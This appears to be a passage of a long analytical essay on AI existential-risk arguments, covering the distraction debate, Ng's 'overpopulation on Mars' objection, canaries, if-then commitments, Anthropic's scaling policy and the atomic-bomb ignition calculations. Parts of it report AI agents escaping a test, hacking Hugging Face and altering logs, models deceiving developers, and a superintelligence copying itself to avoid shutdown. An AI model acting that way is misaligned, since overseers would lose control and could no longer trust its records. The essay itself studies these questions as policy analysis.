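Roache doubts that this is a real problem. Even if it is, it hardly affects warnings about extinction, because nobody needs to imagine a superior being's values to see that the death of everyone alive would be bad. It has more force against some hopes for AI, such as the hope that superintelligent machines will be worthier successors to humanity.

### Nordmann's critique applied to AI

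Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) take up Nordmann's critique in a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of journals in September 2024 and analysed 81 papers. Many of the papers calculate probabilities or dates for a catastrophe, but almost none discuss what a dangerous AI would depend on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics. These are the present conditions that Nordmann wanted people to study. They conclude that the futures described in the papers are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible dangers that policymakers must prioritise.

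Extinction would not be a nice problem to have, though a company might welcome the suggestion that its products are powerful enough to cause it. The review gives good reason to think that many papers support A poorly. But A may still be true, and the review left out the books, reports and blogs where much of the debate takes place.

Nordmann's own test is also more favourable to warnings about AI than the review is. He says one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underlies research that someone is funding now. AI companies use AI to develop AI, so the loop at the centre of an intelligence explosion passes the test. He would presumably advise people to examine that research, and the companies' claims about it, before debating life after superintelligence.

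### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In a 2023 editorial, Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Bareis and colleagues likewise hold that attention to one future inevitably takes resources from something else. Psychologists call a similar idea the finite pool of worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and during wars, but describes the overall evidence as mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents the rival hypothesis that worry about one danger increases worry about others.

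The most direct evidence on AI comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale, and whether it remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

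| What participants rated | First experiment (3,000 Americans) | Second experiment (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Third experiment (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
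| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The reported figures don't rule out a fall of up to about 0.2 points in the third experiment, but that would be small on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

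These results count strongly against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But the participants could give every danger a high rating without having to choose between them, whereas a ministry that hires a specialist in one danger can't spend the same salary on another. A few headlines are also a much weaker stimulus than a pandemic or years of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

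Longer texts can change people's minds about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 Americans, 97 of whom read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. The views of those 97 shifted substantially in one session. The other participants read neutral articles, and it made little difference to their views whether the articles described AI in human terms. The experiment did not test whether concern about one danger displaced concern about another.

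Campaigners have found that talking about extinction doesn't hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against opening with extinction, and recommends a randomised trial from March 2026 in which Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. If talk of extinction does little to concern people, it is unlikely to crowd out their other worries, though it may waste campaigners' time.

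Researchers haven't become preoccupied with extinction either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers from a University College London survey that asked AI researchers what worried them most. About 3% mentioned existential risk and another 4% the alignment or control of AI, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. These figures don't measure how likely the researchers thought extinction was, because someone can consider it a serious possibility and still worry more about something else.

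There is less evidence about institutions, and the two sides interpret it differently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They find little support for either. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and they cite search trends and continued funding as signs that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

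Bareis and colleagues cite a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI as a sign that speculation was shaping policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the governor vetoed it in 2024 and signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes. His decisions show that he did not neglect present harms, but they can't show how much time legislators and their staff might have spent on those harms if nobody had proposed the bill.

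Some measures would help with both kinds of danger, and Price argues that regulators need to deal with them together. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that trade-offs exist. Someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their effort on removing prejudiced material from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that work does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

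## Ng's overpopulation on Mars: is it too early to prepare?

A person can agree that AI may one day threaten humanity and still think it too early to work on the problem. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this view in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that people may have colonised Mars in a few hundred years, and colonists may then be dying of pollution, but nobody can do anything productive about that now.

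Ng claimed that the danger is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. He inferred the second claim from the first, but people can sometimes work usefully on a distant problem. For example, engineers can design a store for nuclear waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years. Nor is a problem always solvable because it is near, since nobody can stop an earthquake that is due tomorrow.

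Ng's evidence that the danger was remote came from machine translation. Translation systems had processed nearly all the texts available in both English and Chinese, yet they still translated worse than people, who could read only a fraction of that in a lifetime. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The systems' poor performance was a good reason to think existing algorithms lacked something, but it didn't show how long researchers would take to find it. Ng said he didn't know whether evil AI was hundreds or thousands of years away. A participant in the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") argued that being uncertain about the date is a reason not to be confident that there is plenty of time.

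His second claim is harder to dismiss. Today's chatbots didn't exist in 2015, so nobody could test safeguards on them. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it wrote its first safety policy in 2023. It described the safeguards for its next models in detail but, as Anthropic (2026) recalls, left those for models several generations away largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what they should be. Some early work on AI safety was therefore likely to be wasted, though not necessarily all of it.

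### Russell's reply

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. Governments would start at once, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they would need.

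This is a good answer to the claim about remoteness but a weaker one to the claim that there is nothing useful to do, because people already have some idea of how to deflect an asteroid. For AI, Russell separately proposes that researchers stop designing machines to pursue a fixed objective. He thinks the danger comes from this basic design, since people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. Researchers can start replacing it in the systems they have now, whether or not the results will carry over to a superintelligence.

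Russell also objects that the Mars comparison is misleading. Worrying about overpopulation there seems absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

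Heavy spending doesn't prove that a project will succeed, as the history of alchemy shows. But Ng's comparison depends on a project that nobody has begun, while AI development is well under way. Mars would also fill up slowly, so the colonists could count themselves every few years and respond when the numbers became worrying. That would be much harder in an intelligence explosion if years of change happened within months.

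### A timing example

Suppose that preparing for a danger takes 15 years, and that the danger has a 1% chance of arriving in any year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. People who start after s years will finish after s + 15 years, so the chance that they will be too late is:

P(too late) = 1 − 0.99^(s + 15)

The table compares this with a danger that has a 0.2% chance of arriving each year, so it takes 500 years to arrive on average. These numbers are invented.

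| When people start preparing | Chance of being too late, at 1% a year | Chance of being too late, at 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 14% | 3% |
| In 10 years | 22% | 5% |
| In 20 years | 30% | 7% |
| In 30 years | 36% | 9% |

The right-hand column roughly fits Ng's guess of hundreds of years. Even there, people who wait 30 years before starting have a 9% chance of being too late, because a danger that takes 500 years on average may come early. Starting now instead of in ten years lowers that chance by about two percentage points, or by eight in the other column.

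If Ng's second claim were true and nothing done in the next ten years could help, people who started now would finish no sooner than people who started in ten years, and would run the same 22% risk of being too late. Waiting would then make sense, although somebody would still have to keep checking whether useful work had become possible. But if preparation took 30 years instead of 15, even people who started now would have a 26% chance of being too late.

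### Canaries and checkpoints

Instead of choosing a starting date in advance, people could wait for a sign that the danger is approaching, which would save a lot of effort if the danger never came. This works if they recognise the sign, if it comes early enough for them to finish preparing, and if they then act on it. In the example above, a sign five years before the danger would be ten years too late for people who hadn't started, but just early enough for people who had already done ten years of the work. If each of the three conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given the others, waiting would work only about half the time.

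Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed some warning signs in MIT Technology Review in 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. One was a program that could decide for itself what it needed to learn and how, like a teenager who wants to drive. The others were cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and success in limited versions of the Turing test. When he told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do, it couldn't answer.

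Etzioni left the full Turing test off his list of early warning signs, or "canaries", because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He thought a warning sign would leave "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do, and that Ng was entirely right until one appeared. He also dismissed planning for very improbable disasters as a modern Pascal's wager.

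But he didn't estimate how long human-level AI would take to arrive after a canary died, or how long the off-switches would take to design, and "ample time" depends on both. *Response to Oren Etzioni* argues that a machine able to do a doctor's whole job would already be very close to human level, so preparation should begin earlier. It compares Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic is spreading. Another contributor added that some questions are only worth answering early, such as which kind of AI research is most likely to lead to systems that people can use safely. In Etzioni's favor, *New article from Oren Etzioni* suggests that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before anyone could use AI doctors or fully self-driving cars, though those solutions might not work for more general systems.

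At least one of the canaries has since died, because chatbots now hold long conversations on difficult subjects and answer the trophy question correctly. Driverless taxis work in some cities but not everywhere, so people can disagree about whether that canary has died. On choosing what to learn, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that thought up research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop. By Etzioni's test, Ng's advice to wait no longer holds.

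Alexa was also a poor choice of canary in 2020. A contributor to the same discussion pointed out that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had already raised the best score on questions like the one about the trophy from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Anyone watching the most familiar system instead of the best one would have missed this. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes choosing the signs more systematically, by asking experts to map which milestones lead to which. People would then at least have to explain why they expect a particular sign to come before the danger.

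A related argument holds that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues call it the checkpoints for intervention argument and find versions of it in several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran automatically. They said humanity could reconsider at many points before then, and could also refuse to give it control of weapons. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that computers were trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI, mainly because of people who might misuse it.

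Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could foresee an attempt to switch it off and guard against it by copying itself elsewhere or becoming too useful to lose. This argument is convincing for a machine far beyond human ability, but less so for the weaker systems that would come first, which people might still be able to stop.

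A 2026 incident shows that people may not notice a problem straight away, even with present systems. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents separate tests of their hacking ability. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter records of their actions. People did find out, which gives Schmidt some support, but they can rely less on noticing problems if agents tamper with the records.

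The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that people would have to recognise what they were about to build and then agree not to build it. New abilities in AI systems have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The checkpoints argument shows that people could prevent a catastrophe, but not that they will.

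### Deciding in advance what to do

If-then commitments are meant to make people act when the sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a given dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready.

In Karnofsky's main example, the "if" is a model's ability to guide someone without expert knowledge through making a chemical or biological weapon. He calls this a tripwire. A developer could release a model that had crossed it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and would have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Testing the ability directly would mean asking people to make weapons, so developers mostly use easier tasks,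 such as questions about biology. A model that fails those probably can't guide someone through making a weapon either. To leave a margin for error, developers can introduce the protections when a model comes near the tripwire.

People can make such a commitment without agreeing about P(A), the probability that the ability will appear. They only have to agree on what would be necessary if it did. Someone who expects the ability next year, and therefore the protections too, can sign the same promise as someone who thinks it will never appear and expects to do little more than run the tests.

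GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in 2023, and promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. The approach has had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against the misuse and theft of its models, although it wasn't certain that the models had crossed the threshold that called for them.

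In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other companies didn't. One reason was that the tripwires were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the protections for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

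Anthropic's other reason was that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Karnofsky had foreseen this and suggested that early commitments might include an escape clause for it. He also warned that voluntary promises wouldn't be enough in the long run. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes this as basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thinks dropping a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it later.

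The threshold closest to an intelligence explosion concerns AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) considers it met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the difference and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

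This threshold became a practical question in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

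The case shows how late a sign can come. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. Benchmark scores improve only after researchers have done the work that improves them. Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations helps with this delay, but outsiders can't fully check the decision because the company hasn't published the forecasts behind it. Outside experts were also surprised. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

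Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all its critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including from its own AI systems. It promises to delay its models if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong argument that they are safe, or if all its leading competitors have better protections. In other cases it says it would strongly consider a pause. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump did not.

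*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is harsher. It suggests that people choosing reasons to pause in 2020 would have included AI systems that deceive people or pretend to share their developers' goals. Such behaviour has since appeared, and development has continued. This is a fair warning about how easily people get used to things, but nobody actually promised to pause for these reasons, and some such promises might have been mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic dropped an early threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, having decided that the abilities it had in mind didn't require stronger protections. It may well have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because its promise had become inconvenient.

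### Measures prepared in advance

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, think current evidence suggests that an intelligence explosion is possible, but they don't claim it is certain. Because progress during one would be faster than ordinary policymaking, they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. In the timing example, this means doing the first ten years of work before the sign appears.

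Their most immediate proposal is to make the signs easier to see. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so research could become largely automated without outsiders knowing. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. They could also place independent inspectors in the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations.

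Governments could also prepare ways to slow an explosion, such as limits on how much AI abilities may increase within a given period and ways to pause particular research in data centres. They could develop methods for checking that rival countries are keeping an agreement, which would address the competition that led Anthropic to weaken its promise. Chan and colleagues also recommend emergency plans, war games and better medical defences against engineered diseases. Some legal and physical safeguards take years to build, so governments would have to start before they knew whether they would need them.

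These proposals are a fairly good answer to Ng's claim that there is nothing productive to do, because a government can write a reporting rule without knowing how a superintelligence would work. But the proposals don't remove the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic, since policymakers would still have to decide how much evidence should trigger each measure. Policymakers could also abuse their powers, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow down every company except the one it favours.

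Reports and war games require so few resources that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion justifies them. A mistaken limit on AI progress could delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives, so governments should want much stronger evidence before imposing one. They can still plan in advance how they would impose it.

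## Igniting the atmosphere: checking an antecedent that experts thought impossible

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb considered whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody disputed that such a fire would kill everyone on Earth, so only the antecedent was in question. Most of the physicists soon considered it impossible, but they calculated the answer instead of trusting their first impressions.

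The physicists' own recollections of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere are mostly less dramatic than the popular story, which often presents the first bomb test as a gamble. In the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts, the scientific director of the bomb project says that the chances of destroying the world are near zero, and the general in charge replies, "Zero would be nice." Some people who warn about an AI arms race cite the test as a case of scientists risking everyone's lives to beat a rival.

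### From Berkeley to the first test

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In 1941, Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes a July 1942 meeting at Berkeley where a small group of theorists took up this idea. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to build a fusion bomb. He also asked whether the same heat might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air.

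Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the stars, told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he did the first calculation and found igniting the atmosphere incredibly unlikely. In *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) remembered the problem as "a question that had to be answered", but one that was settled within a few hours.

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus dates this trip to July 1943, but Bethe and Serber both place it in 1942. Compton recalled that the two men wanted experiments to confirm that the air was safe (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe had based his estimate on theory.

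Teller later asked Emil Konopinski, another physicist from the Berkeley meeting, for a more thorough calculation. Bethe considered the matter closed well before the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. That morning he worried only that a part he had helped to design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would burn.

Not everyone was as calm, partly because the calculations were secret. Bethe said that Compton never saw them. According to Serber, Compton talked about the danger, a document sent to Washington mentioned it, and officials kept asking the physicists about it. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, was so surprised by the brightness of the Trinity flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

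### Why the air doesn't burn

Fusion, like a log fire, goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires an extremely high temperature. In the reaction that the physicists feared most, two nitrogen nuclei collide and form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle. This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, millions of times more per atom than a chemical reaction such as burning hydrogen.

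If the fast-moving products passed all this energy to the nitrogen around them, the reaction might spread. But they also pass some of it to electrons, which have come loose from their atoms in such hot air. Electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and most of the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. The physicists expressed this as a ratio:

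safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

A safety factor above 1 means that the fire dies out.

Bethe (1946) explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why the sun can burn but the air can't. Energy takes a very long time to leave the sun, because so much hot material surrounds the centre. A bomb heats only a small volume, and the energy quickly escapes. The sun also burns slowly. Even at 20 million degrees, its carbon would take several million years to react, whereas bombs of that time heated the surrounding air to only about one million degrees.

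Bethe wrote because the US Navy planned to explode a bomb under water, and some scientists feared it would ignite the oceans. One was Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner who admitted he knew little nuclear physics. Bethe thought his most likely mistake was overlooking a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. So he assumed the strongest resonance possible, and the reaction still fell short of sustaining itself by many powers of ten. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but that physicists would have to repeat the check for any improved bomb before testing it.

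### The safety factor in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the fuller calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report usually called LA-602. It dates from August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, but HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) mistakenly places it six months before. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, so the argument they relied on before the test may have differed in detail from the one in LA-602.

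Because they lacked measurements, the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their physical size allows, that every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV, and that none of this energy leaves the spot where it is produced. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. But the safety factor, the ratio of energy loss to energy gain, fell as the air got hotter. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their admission that its lowest value, about 1.6, was "disquieting".

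That minimum occurs at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, more than 100,000 times hotter than Bethe's figure for the air around a bomb. The hot region would also have to be large. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it gives up its energy, so most of the energy would escape from a much smaller ball of hot air. Heating just the nuclei in a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would take over 20,000 megatons, about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons.

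Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that a still larger ball would be less dangerous, because the X-rays would have further to travel before they escaped and would carry off even more energy by colliding with hot electrons along the way. Wiescher and Langanke take the report's summary to leave open the possibility that much more powerful bombs could ignite the atmosphere. However, according to the next sentence of that summary, which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this energy loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with such bombs.

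LA-602 ends more cautiously. The three physicists mention a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they call further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They had ruled out only the kinds of burning they could think of. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider also had to consider that a safety argument might itself contain a mistake.

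The further work took place at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, when the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb. According to Y-12, a young physicist, Alexander Zucker, began building a machine in the spring of 1951 to fire nitrogen nuclei at a target. He finished in about nine months, partly because he could use a magnet left over from the war. He and Harry Reynolds then found that nitrogen reacts too rarely for ignition to be a credible threat. Their measurements confirmed that LA-602 had exaggerated the danger. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that setting the oceans burning would take about 20 times more deuterium than they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

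### Three in a million

The idea that the physicists knowingly accepted a small chance of ending the world comes mostly from the novelist Pearl Buck. In a 1959 article for The American Weekly, she reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but Inside Science quotes Buck as giving three in one million.

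In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's number in the Bulletin as a real estimate. Bethe answered, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Buck's sentence gives both the largest risk that Compton would accept and an estimate of the actual risk. Compton could have named the largest acceptable risk without calculating anything. The estimate is much harder to believe, because the known calculations compare energy losses with energy gains, and nobody can turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability without also judging how likely each assumption is to be wrong. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to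 risk ending humanity, which doesn't fit well with accepting three chances in a million.

Such a threshold would not have been especially strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting the generations who would never have been born.

Bethe was right that whether the air could burn was a fixed fact, not a matter of chance like a lottery. But someone who doesn't know the answer can still put a probability on ignition, and the physicists at Berkeley didn't know when Teller first asked. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the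 earlier test look riskier.

### What a check is worth

Bethe said in a 1982 interview that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", but he still did the calculation. This was sensible if the check took little enough effort. Economists use the term "value of information" for the benefit of learning something before making a decision.

Suppose that igniting the atmosphere would kill 2.3 billion people, that cancelling the bomb would cost a million lives by prolonging the war, and that diverting a few physicists to check would do as much harm as losing one life. The last two figures are invented. Suppose also that the check always gives the right answer, and that the project stops only if it finds a real danger. If p is the probability of ignition before anyone checks, the expected losses are:

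- going ahead unchecked: p × 2.3 billion
- cancelling at once: 1 million
- checking first: p × 1 million + 1

| Probability of ignition | Go ahead unchecked | Cancel at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23 million lives | 1 million | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,300 | 1 million | 2 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.2 | 1 million | 1 |

If checking were impossible, cancelling would make sense only if the probability of ignition was above about one in 2,300. But checking is worthwhile at any probability above about one in 2.3 billion. Between those figures, the danger is too unlikely to justify cancelling the project but likely enough to justify looking into it. The upper figure is a million times the lower one because the loss from cancelling is a million times the loss from checking. Someone who expects far fewer deaths from cancelling the bomb would cancel at a lower probability,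 but would have just as much reason to check.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a check detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the probability of ignition was initially one in a million, an alarm would raise it only to about one in 11,000. That is still too low to justify cancelling, so the right response would be to check again. A second alarm from an independent check would raise the probability to about one in 125, and cancelling would then make sense.

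Even a perfect check could not have saved anyone if the army had intended to explode the bomb whatever the physicists found. Another check also adds little once several agree. Dudley wanted someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer, but by 1975 physicists had measured the reaction and exploded bombs thousands of times more powerful than Trinity's. The research had other uses, though. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, Wiescher said that the fear of ignition had led physicists to measure fusion reactions better, which helped them understand the stars.

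### "Big bang, low bar"

Price thinks people who dismiss a possible catastrophe should bear more of the burden of proof, and sums up the general principle as "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose people ignored any risk with an expected loss below a thousandth of a life. They could then ignore a danger to seven people if its probability was below one in 7,000, but a danger to all eight billion people alive today only if its probability was below one in eight trillion.

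His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, and their managers at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers reversed their recommendation.

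NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The accident happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one disaster in 25 flights is about 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers'.

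The engineers' warning concerned a particular part they knew well, and NASA could have reduced the danger by waiting for warmer weather. Teller's suggestion was much more speculative, but Bethe still did calculations to check it. Price asks whether people who dismiss a danger have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong, which NASA's managers had not done. He makes the same complaint about Nature's 2023 editorial on AI, which treated warnings of extinction as fearmongering even though several leading researchers in the field had given them.

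Price considers the objection that engineers can base their probabilities on evidence while nobody can do so for AI. He replies that this is only a difference of degree, since NASA had no large statistical trials of O-rings in freezing weather either, and decision-makers must often rely on rough expert judgements. This is a good reason not to wait for perfect numbers, but rough judgements can differ enormously, as they did at NASA, where they ranged from one in 100 to one in 100,000. With a range that wide, finding out why the experts disagree may be more useful than averaging their answers.

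The other objection is that the principle might forbid almost anything, because someone can always describe a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price admits that the point is reasonable and says people would have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. But he says it doesn't apply to AI, where experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. The objection also has less force if a low probability is reason only to check a danger, not to stop the project, because a check can be as quick as the few hours the physicists at Berkeley spent.

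A check on an intelligence explosion would be slower and less conclusive. Bethe could answer Teller quickly because he only had to compare two rates, and he already knew the physics behind both. Nobody has equally reliable equations for how fast AI would improve itself.

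## The Large Hadron Collider: when the safety argument itself may be wrong

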